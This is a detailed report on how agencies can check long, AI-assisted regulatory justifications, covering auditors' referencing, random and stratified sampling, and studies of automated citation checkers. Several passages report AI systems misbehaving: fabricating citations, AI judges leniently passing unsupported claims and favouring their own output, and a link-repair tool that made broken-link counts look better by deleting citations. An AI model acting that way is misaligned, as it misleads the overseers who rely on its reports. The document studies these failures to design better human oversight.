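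Wagner cites a study of EPA's hazardous-waste rules in which industry commented on 96% and environmental groups on 44%. This fits the argument but doesn't show that volume caused the difference, since environmental groups have less money for everything. Learner (2011), in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, largely agreed with Wagner. Learner runs an environmental law centre, and so belongs to the side that tends to drop out.

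When Wagner was writing, padding a file cost money because lawyers and consultants charge for their time. Language models have removed much of that cost for both agencies and commenters. Small groups can now produce long comments too, and could use a model to search the record. That may help them take part, but their comments also lengthen the record.

Yoo's experiment offers a little more support. Larger evidence packages were associated with more misuse of evidence (a correlation of 0.455, where 1 would be a perfect relationship) and had almost no relationship with usefulness (−0.029). This is weak evidence, because the packages also differed in content.

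Wagner's simplest remedy is to limit the length of comments. One trade association's comments on EPA proposals took up about a foot and a half of shelf space. For the appeal, it had to cut its case to 100 pages, and its representative later admitted that on many of the abandoned points "we were just whining". Wagner also wants courts to send back rules with incomprehensible preambles. The standard would be modest, requiring only that a law student be able to understand most of a preamble after a few hours. European data protection law similarly requires intelligible explanations of some automated decisions.

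### What a page limit might remove

The risk in shortening a record is that whoever decides what to cut may cut the part that matters. In *Gerber v. Norton* (2002), a federal appeals court sent a wildlife permit back to the agency because the public had not been able to see a map of land elsewhere that was supposed to make up for the harm to wildlife. Wagner cites the case to show how complete courts expect the record to be, but it also shows that one missing page can prevent people from commenting properly.

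The asylum summaries have the same problem on a larger scale. They are short by design, and some left out information the caseworker needed.

Wagner replies that good filters "would not blot out communications" but would make people digest their material before sending it. A page limit alone can't guarantee this, because the writers choose what to remove. If the water authority had to cut its table from seven rows to six, it should drop the salmon row, but it would be tempted to drop the consultant's measurement, the only row that counts against it.

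A safer approach is to limit only what the reviewer has to read first. The water authority can put its reasons on one page and keep the full survey, the register and the farm's application in the file, one click away. The limit should not apply to the list of contrary and excluded evidence, because drafters could otherwise gain space by shortening it.

This list could become very long for a rule with 700,000 comments, so staff could give each distinct objection one row, with a link to all the comments that raise it. The person or model that groups the comments may put an unusual and important objection in the wrong group, so outsiders also need to be able to search the original comments.

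Companies could still send thousands of pages. But if the agency could rely only on claims in the table, no page could support the decision until someone at the agency had found the relevant fact, recorded its location and signed their name to it.

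## How do professional auditors check large bodies of evidence?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checks every sentence of its reports against the evidence before it publishes them. Auditors of company accounts usually have too many transactions for that, so they check a sample and use probability to work out what the result shows about the full set. A regulator with 300 data points could check all of them or a sample.

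### A link for every sentence

A GAO team usually includes several analysts, a methodologist, a lawyer and a communications specialist. According to GAO's blog, the team links each sentence of the draft to the evidence behind it, a step called indexing. Staff used to do this with binders of paper but now do it electronically. An analyst from outside the team then opens every link and approves or rejects each sentence, a step called referencing. The referencer has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient and credible, so a link to a real but irrelevant study should fail.

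In the pipeline example, the referencer would catch the misreading of table 6 but might miss the newer edition, because the link leads only to the edition the team used.

GAO also teaches the method in a half-day course, *Fundamental Concepts for Indexing and Referencing* (2021), whose outline includes tracing and verifying summary documents. An agency that uses AI to summarise public comments would need to trace the summary back to the comments in this way, because a link from the preamble to the summary shows only that the summary contains the claim.

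The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits military contractors, has a similar procedure. According to DCAA's *Independent Reference Review*, an experienced auditor checks the facts, figures and dates, whether the evidence supports the findings, and whether the conclusions follow logically. The reviewer can't have worked on the audit or report directly to the person in charge of it. A regulator could copy the supervision rule, because a reviewer may find it hard to fail a file that their boss is waiting for. A small office may have nobody who qualifies and would have to borrow a reviewer from elsewhere.

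### What counts as enough evidence

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2007), known as the Yellow Book, requires auditors to have "sufficient, appropriate evidence", which roughly means enough evidence of good enough quality. Auditors have to follow every requirement that uses the word "must". They can depart from one that uses "should" in rare cases, if they document their reasons and show that they achieved the same aim another way. If they can't meet a requirement, they have to disclose which one and how this affected the audit, or could have.

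The current edition of GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. Performance audits assess how well government programmes work.

Most agencies would dislike adding such a disclosure to a justification, but the signing official would learn far more from a sentence like "we did not check 40 of the 300 data points" than from a general assurance that staff had reviewed the file.

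Auditors also have to assess the data inside a source. GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* lists three possible verdicts: sufficiently reliable for the purpose, not sufficiently reliable, and of undetermined reliability. Auditors might choose the last one if they can't get the documents they need or if someone has deleted the original files. A figure from a chatbot would also be of undetermined reliability until somebody found and examined its source.

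Auditors remain responsible for using reliable data, even if whoever requested the audit is happy to use data of undetermined reliability. Bad planning does not excuse using such data, and auditors who have a compelling reason to do so need to consult management and explain the limitations in the report. When time is short, GAO wants them to test at least the data that are critical to answering the question, which in a justification are the decisive claims.

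### Who checks the auditors, and what it costs

GAO inspects its own quality controls every year and says that auditors from other countries inspect them every three years. But the last two outside reviews on GAO's list covered 2016 and 2022, six years apart.

Nordling, Rypdal and colleagues led the latest peer review of GAO, with a team from the national audit offices of Norway, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden. *International Peer Review of the Performance and Financial Audit Practices* (2023) reports that the team examined the files of 24 performance audits and three financial audits, and looked at the evidence for key findings in three more detailed case studies. The team gave GAO a "Pass", meaning that GAO had a suitable quality system and followed it. The rating doesn't measure how many wrong sentences referencers miss. The team picked the audits by judgement, to get a reasonable cross-section,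 so the results can't be used to calculate an error rate for all GAO reports.

In fiscal year 2022, GAO had a budget of $744 million and around 3,370 staff, and it issued 535 reports. That comes to about $1.4 million and six staff per report, but these figures cover all of GAO's work, including research and testimony to Congress. GAO doesn't appear to publish the cost of referencing alone.

Referencing is probably a small part of the cost of a GAO report. If a report has 800 sentences and each takes ten minutes to check, referencing would take 133 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $13,300, or 1% of the average cost of a report. Most of the expense probably comes from collecting the evidence, which GAO has to do anyway. An agency that starts from an AI draft may still have to collect the evidence.

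### What a random sample can prove

An office that can't check every data point can check a random sample. The result depends on how many data points the file contains (N), how many are bad (D), and how many the reviewer checks (n).

Write C(N, n) for the number of different ways to choose n items from N. This is the number of samples the reviewer could draw. A sample without any bad data points must come entirely from the N − D good ones, so there are C(N − D, n) of those. If every sample is equally likely, then:

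chance of finding no bad data points = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

The HHS grant notices cited seven articles, five of which were bad. A reviewer who checked two at random would have had a 20/21 chance, or about 95%, of finding at least one bad citation, because only one of the 21 possible pairs consists of the two good articles. Checking a single article would have found a bad citation with probability 5/7, or about 71%. At two minutes per existence check, the rate assumed in the 90-hour budget, HHS could very likely have discovered the problem in four minutes, as long as the reviewer didn't accept a near match.

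The formula is standard in other fields. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, uses it to decide how many places in a building to test for contamination. The laboratory notes that the formula works equally well for any finite set of items.

Suppose that 15 of the 300 data points in a file, or 5%, are bad. A reviewer who checks 54 at random has a 4.7% chance of finding none of the bad ones. If all 54 are good, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the data points in the file are bad. This means that a file with 15 or more bad data points would pass the test less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the file has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how careful its drafters usually are.

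A simpler formula, which treats the supply of items as unlimited, gives 59 checks. The US food inspection service (FSIS) uses it in *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) to calculate the chance of finding at least one violation as 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the share of items that violate the rules and n is the number checked. In a file of 300, 54 checks are enough because each good data point the reviewer checks slightly raises the share of bad ones among the rest.

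Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, give two shortcuts for officials who audit elections. The "Rule of Three" is to check enough items to expect three bad ones in the sample. If 15 of 300 items are bad, that means 3 × 300 / 15 = 60 checks. The other shortcut needs a calculator but is almost exact. For 95% confidence, the number of checks is (N − (D − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/D)), rounded up, where N is the total number of items and D is the number of bad ones. In the same example, this gives 54 checks.

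The number of checks barely increases with the length of the file:

| Data points in the file | Checks needed to show that fewer than 5% are bad | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 | 77% |
| 300 | 54 | 18% |
| 3,000 | 58 | 2% |

So a very long justification is not much harder to sample than a moderately long one. Checking a fixed share, such as 10%, would mean only three checks in the shortest file but 300 in the longest. Aslam and colleagues criticize fixed percentages in election audits, such as California's 1%, for the same reason.

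### One fatal error

The required sample grows quickly as bad data points become rarer. The first two rows below use the rates of all errors and of serious errors in medical journals.

| Bad data points among 300 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Chance that 60 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 16 | Over 99.9% |
| 24 | 34 | 99.6% |
| 15 | 54 | 97% |
| 3 | 189 | 49% |
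| 1 | 285 | 20% |

If only one data point is bad, the chance of finding it is n/N, so 95% confidence takes 285 checks. If the outdated leak rate is the only error in the pipeline file, a reviewer who spends 12 hours on 60 existence and support checks has a four in five chance of missing it. Random sampling works well for measuring carelessness, but it seldom finds a single decisive error.

Election auditors decide how many bad items to look for by asking how many it would take to change the result. Aslam and colleagues give the example of a county with 400 precincts where the winner leads by 1% of the vote. They assume that a cheat wouldn't risk changing more than 20% of the votes in any precinct. Moving 20% from one candidate to the other changes the gap in that precinct by 40 percentage points, so changing the result would require altering at least 2.5% of precincts, or ten. Checking 103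 precincts gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten.

A regulator can likewise ask how many data points in a file would have to be wrong to change the decision. If a decision rests on 40 separate studies and would stand even if any 14 data points were wrong, finding no errors in a sample of 54 is reasonable evidence that the decision is safe. In the pipeline file, one wrong number is enough to reverse the decision, so the sample gives very little protection.

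These calculations also assume that the reviewer recognises every bad data point they check. The specialists in the *DeepFact* study may have missed up to half of the planted errors. A reviewer who misses half will find no errors in 54 checks of a file with 15 bad data points about 24% of the time, rather than 4.7%. Restoring the original confidence takes roughly twice as many checks.

Auditors can examine every item and still miss errors. *AS 2315* calls this nonsampling risk. The standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Checking more data points therefore doesn't replace someone who understands the subject.

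### Choosing what to check

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) tells company auditors to individually examine every item they can't risk missing and to sample from the rest. A regulator taking the same approach would check every decisive claim.

Suppose 30 of the 300 data points are decisive. The reviewer checks all 30, then a random 51 of the other 270. If none of the 51 is bad, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 270 are. At 12 minutes each, the 81 existence and support checks take about 16 hours. But a decisive claim that the drafters labelled as background has only a 19% chance of being in the sample.

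When many numbers each affect the result a little and nobody can clearly separate decisive claims from background ones, a reviewer can give higher-stakes claims a greater chance of being sampled. Financial auditors do this with dollar-unit sampling, in which a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be chosen as a $1,000 one. If 30 data points each get ten times the weight of the other 270, then 60 random draws, with repeats allowed, have a 65% chance of including any given one of the 30, compared with 20% for an unweighted sample of 60 different points. Checking all 30 would take half as many checks and include it every time.

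Weighting a sample by recorded dollar value can also mislead auditors. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, dollar-unit sampling assumes that errors are overstatements. An invoice recorded at $100 is unlikely to be chosen, even if the true amount is $100,000. A regulator using this method would likewise be unlikely to check a cost that the drafters wrongly put at almost nothing. Regulators may benefit from help with such designs. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) generally requires auditors to consult a sampling specialist when they apply complex statistical concepts.

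The reviewer should draw the sample after the drafters submit the file. If an office always checks the executive summary, or the first 54 footnotes, drafters will learn to be careful there and relax elsewhere. Someone who wanted to hide a bad number would put it in a part that nobody checks. Choosing the sample with a random number generator avoids this, and the reviewer can save the generator's settings so that others can confirm the reviewer didn't pick the easiest sources.

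### When the errors come in clusters

One unreliable source can make many data points wrong at once. Suppose a file cites 30 sources ten times each, and one of the sources is an invented report, so all ten data points that cite it are bad. A reviewer has time for 60 checks and could spread them in three ways:

| How the reviewer chooses 60 data points | Chance of finding the invented report |
|---|---|
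| All ten data points from each of six random sources | 20% |
| 60 random data points from the whole file | 90% |
| Two random data points from each of the 30 sources | 100% |

Checking six sources completely is by far the worst of these methods here, because the invented report has only a six in 30 chance of being chosen. Its advantage is that the reviewer opens only six documents. Random checks across the whole file do much better, and the formula still holds however the errors are clustered.

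The last row shows a stratified sample, in which the reviewer divides the file into groups, here by source, and checks some data points from each. Even one check per source, or 30 in total, would certainly expose the invented report. If the source were real and only five of its ten data points were wrong, two checks per source, or 60 in total, would catch at least one error 78% of the time, compared with 67% for 60 random checks.

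Data points can also be usefully grouped by subject or drafter, as well as by source. A model may be reliable on engineering but poor on case law, or one drafter may have pasted in AI output while colleagues read the studies. If the legal section has only ten of the 300 data points, a random sample of 54 will miss it entirely about 13% of the time. PCAOB notes that dividing items into similar groups can also reduce the number of checks an auditor needs.

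### When to send the file back

A reviewer who finds three bad data points in a random sample of 54 should not approve the file once the drafters have corrected those three. The sample suggests that the whole file has about 17, so about 14 would probably remain. Company auditors have to make this kind of projection. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who finds $3,000 of overstatements in 50 items out of 1,000 projects $60,000 for all of them.

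An agency can avoid the argument by setting an error limit in advance and returning any file that exceeds it. Haney describes a version for payment claims in which the auditor checks a "probe" sample of 30 claims and moves to a full sample if the error rate exceeds a threshold such as 5%. At that threshold, two errors in the probe sample (6.7%) would trigger a full sample, but one (3.3%) would not.

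The table compares this rule with two stricter ones, for a file of 300 data points.

| Rule | Chance of returning a file with 24 bad data points | Chance of returning a file with 3 bad data points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 checks, return at two errors | 72% | 3% |
| 54 checks, return at one error | 99% | 45% |
| 54 checks, return at two errors | 95% | 8% |

The 30-check rule lets through more than a quarter of files with error rates as high as the medical literature's. Returning a file for any error catches nearly all of these, but it sends back almost half of the files with only three errors, which would annoy careful drafters and delay decisions. The last rule seems a reasonable compromise and takes about 11 hours of existence and support checks.

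Some errors should be enough on their own to send a file back. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the cause of an error as well as its size, and to investigate more broadly if they find fraud. An invented study suggests that nobody opened the source, so a single one is a good reason to return the file, whereas a wrong page number isn't. Any error in a decisive claim should also send the file back. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* describes audits in which auditors expect to find no defects and a single failure of any kind is enough to trigger action.

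The agency also needs a rule for sources that the reviewer can't open, such as paywalled reports or dead links. The PCAOB has auditors consider whether their conclusion would change if they counted the missing items as errors. If it would, they look for other evidence. A regulator could be stricter and count every unavailable source as an error, which would encourage drafters to save copies.

Drafters may ask the reviewer to check more data points, hoping to lower the error rate. If reviewers keep checking more until the result looks acceptable, they will approve too many bad files. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) has auditors consult a statistician before they continue testing a sample that exceeds the acceptable number of errors. When drafters resubmit a returned file, the reviewer should draw a new sample, especially if they used a model to rewrite the file.

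Returning files is useful mainly because the drafters have to do most of the work. If the reviewer spends 11 hours on a sample and sends the file back, the drafters need around 60 hours to check all 300 data points, so they would do better to check the file before they submit it. The threat of returning a file is weaker if a minister wants the decision by Friday and can overrule the reviewer.

### Evidence that was never in the file

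Even the largest sample can't reveal an omission, such as the state regulator's inspection trial in the pipeline example.

Company auditors have the same problem with unpaid bills that a company has left out of its accounts. The PCAOB points out that auditors can't find the missing bills by sampling the recorded ones. They have to start from a different list that would include them, such as the payments the company made in the following months. If it paid a supplier in January for goods it received in December, the December accounts should show the debt. To look for missing sales, auditors can start from shipping documents.

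GAO also checks for missing data separately from accuracy. When it assessed the government's public spending data for the last quarter of fiscal year 2018, it tested accuracy by comparing a random sample with agencies' own records. It also reported that awards from 39 financial assistance programmes were missing altogether, down from 160 in one quarter of 2017.

A reviewer of the pipeline rule could pick items from a list of state pipeline regulators, a new literature search, or the public comments, and check whether the justification addresses them. By the same sampling formula, if only one of 50 state regulators has run a trial, asking a random 20 gives a 40% chance of finding it. The question fits in a short email, so the reviewer might as well ask all 50. But this method only finds evidence that somebody has put on a list, so it would still miss a trial run by a foreign regulator or a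 pipeline company.

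## Can software do the checking?

An automated checker splits a draft into claims, opens the cited sources and reports which claims they support. Most checkers use a language model to read the text, which makes them very cheap. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades an AI-written research report and checks its claims for about $0.50 to $1. At the rates in the 90-hour budget, having a person check whether the sources support 300 data points would cost $5,000.

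AI-written reports need checking. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested citations produced by 14 models. For the strongest models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the sources were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of the citations passed a fact check. At those rates, between 69 and 183 of 300 data points would fail. The researchers calibrated AI judges against human reviews and then used them to grade the citations, so the figures include the judges' errors.

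### From a draft to a list of flags

A checker starts by splitting the text into claims. In tests by Han and colleagues, models found 91% to 96% of the claims that human annotators had marked. At 91%, a checker would miss about 27 of 300 claims, and its final output wouldn't mention them. Splitting can also change a claim's meaning. If the draft says "1.8 serious leaks" and the software shortens this to "1.8 leaks", table 6 of the safety board's report supports the shortened version, so the software misses the error. Tables in the draft also cause problems. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of citation mistakes by AI research tools, excludes numbers in table cells from its main analysis, but a cost-benefit table may contain the most important numbers in a preamble.

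The software then has to match each claim to a citation, which is hard because writers don't repeat a footnote after every sentence. Han and colleagues have a model look back for earlier sentences that the claim depends on and use their citations. In their example, one sentence says that solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories and cites a source. The next sentence attributes this to layering different materials and has no footnote, so the software checks it against the same source. A later sentence says the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. Nothing earlier in the text supports this, so the software labels it as having no source.

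If the software borrows the wrong citation, it usually raises a false alarm, because the borrowed source still has to support the claim. A worse error is classifying a claim as not needing a source at all. The models had F1 scores of about 80 out of 100 on this task. F1 combines the share of correct items that a system finds with the share of its picks that are correct.

Next, the software fetches the source. The simplest test requests the link and passes it if the server returns a success code, but a login page can return one too. A link may also work for one reader but not another. In *L-MARS*, Yuan and Wang (2026) had Google's Gemini check legal claims against the web pages cited for them. A person then checked 65 of the claims without seeing Gemini's answers, using an AI tool to open the pages. In 25 of the 65 cases, Gemini and the person disagreed about whether the page was available.

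The paper probably describes these 25 the wrong way round. It reports that 15 of the 20 links Gemini had reached were dead when the person tried them, and that Gemini had labelled 10 of the 15 links the person reached as unreachable. That would leave only five links that both could open, yet the paper also reports 35 claims where neither labelled the link unreachable. The numbers fit if Gemini labelled 20 links unreachable and the person opened 15 of them, while the person labelled 15 unreachable and Gemini had opened 10 of those. The sampling plan, which took five claims per label from each of four systems, also gives 20 unreachable links.

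Yuan and Wang suggest that the two checks used different network connections and slightly different definitions of "unreachable", and that some pages changed between the checks. Saving a copy of each source in the file would avoid most of these problems.

Once it has the source, the software looks for the relevant passage. Reading whole documents is expensive, so many systems retrieve only the passages that seem to match the claim. In one comparison by Han and colleagues, retrieval cut the cost by almost three quarters but lowered the F1 score for support checks from about 92 to 87. Retrieval might miss context such as a footnote to table 6 saying that the figures include minor leaks.

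### How good is the judgement of support?

The last judgement is whether the passage supports the claim. Researchers usually test it by comparing an AI judge with a person, but two judges will sometimes agree by luck. If each of them marked a random half of the claims as supported, they would agree on half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

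A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the legal audit, kappa was 0.458 on whether the source supported the claim. If chance agreement was 50%, the judges agreed on about 73% of claims. The AI judge failed the test because Yuan and Wang had set a minimum kappa of 0.55 in advance. Leaving out claims with disputed or dead links raised kappa only to 0.518, so broken links did not account for all of the disagreement. Yuan and Wang still use the AI judge to compare systems with each other, but they don't claim that any individual label is reliable.

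AI judges also tend to be lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and an AI judge agreed 69% of the time on whether sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the AI passed a claim that the researcher did not. That is about 26% of all claims, which would be about 79 in a file of 300. Some of the disputed claims were hard to interpret, and agreement rose to 75% after the researchers excluded one system whose claims caused many of the disagreements.

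### What happens to the flags

A flag doesn't prove that a claim is false. The software may have failed to open a paywalled report or find the right page, so a person has to check each flagged claim.

Suppose 24 of the 300 data points are seriously wrong, and a software checker catches nine in ten of them but also flags one in ten of the others. It would flag about 49 claims, 22 of them correctly, and miss two serious errors. At ten minutes per claim, a reviewer could check the flagged claims in about eight hours, compared with 50 hours for all 300. But the flagged claims are likely to be the difficult ones. If they take an hour each, and the reviewer also spends nine hours on a random sample of 54 claims that passed, the total is 58 hours and the software saves no time.

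Canale (2026) makes the same point about automated reviews of company projects in *The Last Human Gate*. Software can handle most cases and still increase the total work once exceptions, corrections and maintenance are included. An agency should therefore time the whole process, including the handling of flags, before cutting reviewers.

### Reviewers with and without a tool

The best evidence that a checking tool can help people comes from *FactReview*, named after a program that checks scientific papers. The program looks up each reference in scholarly databases, compares the paper with related work, goes through its derivations and, when possible, runs the paper's code. It links every verdict to a sentence in the paper and to the evidence for the verdict.

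Ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience took part in the study. Each of 36 papers had three reviewers. One worked alone, one had a report from Codex (OpenAI's general coding agent), and one had a report from FactReview.

| Help | Known issues found per paper | Minutes per paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 |
| Codex | 7.1 | 33.7 |
| FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 |

The times include reading the AI report and checking its evidence, but not the time the software took to produce the report. FactReview's model fees averaged $3.20 per paper.

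The comparison may overstate FactReview's performance, because the program helped create the answer key. It proposed claims, which annotators then corrected, added to and judged, so the key was more likely to include problems in claims that the program can recognise. The students were also reviewing papers in their own areas, whereas a preamble usually covers several fields.

The 36 papers came from a group of 60, and the published totals imply that those 60 had an average of at least 22 known issues each. Even the students with FactReview therefore probably found fewer than half of the known issues, and students without it found about a quarter at most.

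A separate test on 300 papers measured how often software passed a claim that annotators considered flawed or questionable. The rate was 6.8% for FactReview, 15.3% for Codex, and 29.6% for a model asked to assess the paper in a single request. All three used the same model, GPT-5.5, so the difference came from the procedure. FactReview also failed to pass 22% of the claims that annotators judged sound.

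A regulator could easily copy the way FactReview divides the work. The model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, but an ordinary program with fixed rules decides the final verdict. When the researchers gave the model the same evidence and rules and let it decide the verdict, the share of bad claims that passed rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

Redoing calculations was less successful. Of 28 papers with published code, only 14 had at least one experiment that ran to completion, and eight produced a result that the software could use to test a claim. Missing files and data were the most common obstacle. Calculations would be much easier to redo if the agency put its inputs and formulas in the file.

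### Eligibility rules that a computer can run

Software can be more exact when the decision follows written rules. CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, must send applicants letters explaining its decisions. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a system that tests whether the reason in a letter justifies the outcome under the regulations (*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, 2025).

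OpenAI's o1 model translated each regulation into a logical rule, which the system stores with the regulation's section number. The model also translated the agency's explanation into the same terms. A solver, a conventional program that looks for contradictions, then tests whether the rules, the facts and the outcome can all be true together.

In one case, the agency stopped benefits for a person living alone because their income was too high. They had earned $728.11 and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. The total of $2,678.41 was over the $2,082 limit, so the solver found the agency's letter consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction and cited section 63-409.111, which contains the income rule.

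The researchers tested this on 50 real cases, each with its true outcome and with the reversed one. The system was correct about 98% of the time. It was less reliable at identifying the rule that the reversed decision broke, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship (1 is perfect).

However, reversing the outcome creates an obvious error. Errors in real letters are more likely to come from applying the right rule to the wrong income or overlooking an exemption. The solver can't verify that the person received $1,950.30, so someone still has to compare that figure with the payment record.

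In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe a commercial system, made by their employer Aethis, that encodes rules such as those on UK citizenship. It links each rule to a document, a section and a direct quotation, so a lawyer can compare the rule with the law. If the AI model gives no valid citation, the software picks the most similar passage, which may be a neighbouring clause. Aethis guarantees only that the software applies the encoded rules correctly, not that the model found every relevant clause or encoded it properly. A missed exemption would affect every applicant who relied on it.

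This approach suits an office that decides thousands of similar cases, because experts can check the rules once and use them repeatedly. It would help much less with the pipeline rule, where the main uncertainty is how often old pipes leak.

### Which of the five questions can software answer?

Software is best at checking whether a source exists. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a citation as real only if its main details, such as title, authors, journal and year, match a record in an authoritative source. This standard would have caught all five bad citations in the HHS grant notices, including the three that resembled real articles. It works less well for sources that may not be in any database, such as a small organisation's old pamphlet or an agency's internal report.

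Support checks are good enough to help a reviewer decide where to look first, but too lenient to replace one, especially for decisive claims.

Software can partly check whether a source is current. Yuan and Wang asked a model about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Without a search tool, the model answered that the order was still in force, but with one it found that President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025. A checker could look for a later edition of the leak report in the same way. But judging whether pipeline operators report their leaks honestly takes someone who understands the industry.

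Relevance is harder to check, even when it means only that a source is on topic. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six AI judges independently labelled claims and their sources. They disagreed on relevance 263 times and on factual support 115 times. Most of the relevance disagreements involved sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim. One test claim, for example, was that the Taylor series in mathematics is a finite sum, but the cited textbook defines it as infinite.

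If the agency provides its formulas, an auditor can use a spreadsheet to test whether a number matters to the decision. For example, changing the leak rate from 1.8 to 1.1 shows that the rule would lose money. No such test exists for a general statement about public safety, so a person has to judge how much the decision depends on it.

Omissions remain the hardest errors for software to find. FactReview searches for related work that a paper doesn't cite. Switching off its literature check lowered the share of known issues it found by 14.6 percentage points, more than switching off any other check. But the literature check also tests citations and claims of novelty, so the figure doesn't show how many omissions FactReview found.

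When Han and colleagues gave AI judges expert-written lists of what a good report on each topic should contain, the correlation between the AI judges' scores and those of human experts rose from 0.64 to 0.73. The correlation between the human experts was 0.81. Software may therefore detect a missing inspection trial more easily if an engineer has already put "results of trials in other states" on a checklist.

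### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

If one model drafts a file and a similar model checks it, both may misread a table in the same way. AI models also tend to favour their own output when they act as judges. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research on this bias in *GANDR*, a study of AI-written legal answers, and for that reason had a model from another company grade the answers. An agency has the same reason not to let a model approve its own draft.

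Asking the same model repeatedly is a poor safeguard. Simpson and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 seven questions it had already got wrong, all about rules with nested exceptions, and asked each one ten times. All 70 answers were wrong, so a majority vote would not have corrected any of the mistakes.

Different models can also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't prove that they are right. In the legal audit, Gemini and a Claude model had a kappa of 0.683 on 57 claims, which was higher than the agreement between Gemini and the person. This comparison is rough because the samples differed.

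The usual reply is to have a separate critic look for errors in the draft. Qian and colleagues tested this with two copies of the same model. The first wrote the answer. The second saw the question, the sources and the finished draft, but not the first copy's reasoning, and checked every claim against its source. On a sample of 148 claims, this critic flagged 88% of those that two law-trained annotators considered poorly supported, and 80% of its flags were right. So a model can catch many of its own mistakes when it doesn't see the reasoning that led to them, though it was much worse at identifying the type of mistake.

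In one example, the draft said that a contract did not address who owned intellectual property, and cited a clause about sharing revenue. The critic flagged the citation. No single clause can show that something is missing, so a reviewer would have to read the whole contract to confirm the claim.

The critic helped find problems but not fix them. When Qian and colleagues made the system rewrite each answer until it passed a strict version of the critic's test, the share of answers that were correct and had only valid citations fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. Yuan and Wang had a similar problem with software that repaired dead links. Unreachable citations fell from 2.4% of claims to 0.9%, which a regulator counting only broken links would have taken as an improvement. But claims with no citation rose from 13% to 37%, partly because the software deleted citations it couldn't replace.

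Using a model from another company may help, but the procedure seems to matter more. The *FactReview* researchers ran both FactReview and the single-request method on two models, using 60 papers. The table shows the share of flawed or questionable claims that each combination passed:

| Method | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Single request | 30.2% | 26.8% |
| FactReview | 7.2% | 8.5% |

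Changing the method made a difference of 18 to 23 percentage points, compared with one to three for changing the model. But the researchers tested each model separately, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors the two models would catch together. Qian and colleagues also left testing a critic from a different model family for future work.

The most encouraging result comes from combining two kinds of checker. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) used both a rule-based program and a language model to trace numbers in papers written by AI agents back to evidence. On the claims held back for testing, the program accepted 57, of which six were wrong. The model rejected five of those six and none of the 51 correct ones. Of the 52 claims that both accepted, 51 were correct.

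That is a small sample, and the two together accepted only 54% of the claims that people could trace, so a reviewer would still have many claims to check. The model was also given only the evidence that the program had retrieved. If the program retrieved the outdated leak report, both would probably accept the outdated rate. The paper recommends using the model to sort the remaining claims for human review, not to make the final decision.

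### Planting errors to test the checker

An agency can measure a checker's accuracy by giving it a file with known errors. Staff start with claims that they have already verified, then change some of them. In a copy of the pipeline file, they could:

- replace a rate of 1.4 with 1.8
- delete the word "serious"
- cite a report that doesn't exist
- swap the latest edition of a source for an older one
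- remove a trial that counts against the rule, to see whether the software finds it again.

The agency should report the results separately for each type of error. A checker that catches every invented report but no outdated figures could still score well on average. Staff also need to count how many correct claims the checker flags, because one that flags everything would catch every planted error.

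The number of planted errors matters too. If the software catches 54 out of 60, its true catch rate for similar errors is probably between 80% and 95%. If 59 are planted and it catches all 59, the agency can use the same calculation as food inspectors to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is above 95%.

Staff can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose they add 20 errors to a copy of a new draft, and the checker finds 15 of them along with 18 real errors. It caught 75% of the planted errors, so if the real ones were equally easy to find, the draft had about 24 real errors, of which about six remain. The estimate will be too low if the real errors are subtler than the planted ones, which is likely when staff plant obvious errors such as reversed decisions.

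Subtle changes are hard for software to judge. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI evaluators could recognise 119 deliberate changes to the quality of research reports. A method that included comparing two versions side by side averaged an F1 score of 64.2, against 37.8 for a method that scored each report on its own. A regulator normally has only one version of a file, so the lower score may be closer to what it should expect.

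One test is not enough, because a model can change after an agency has approved it. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's score on a set of insurance questions rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, although the model's name and version had not changed. A later change could lower the score. An agency could keep a planted file that the software's supplier has never seen, run it through the checker every month, and return to human checks if the catch rate falls.

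## What does the law require officials to have verified?

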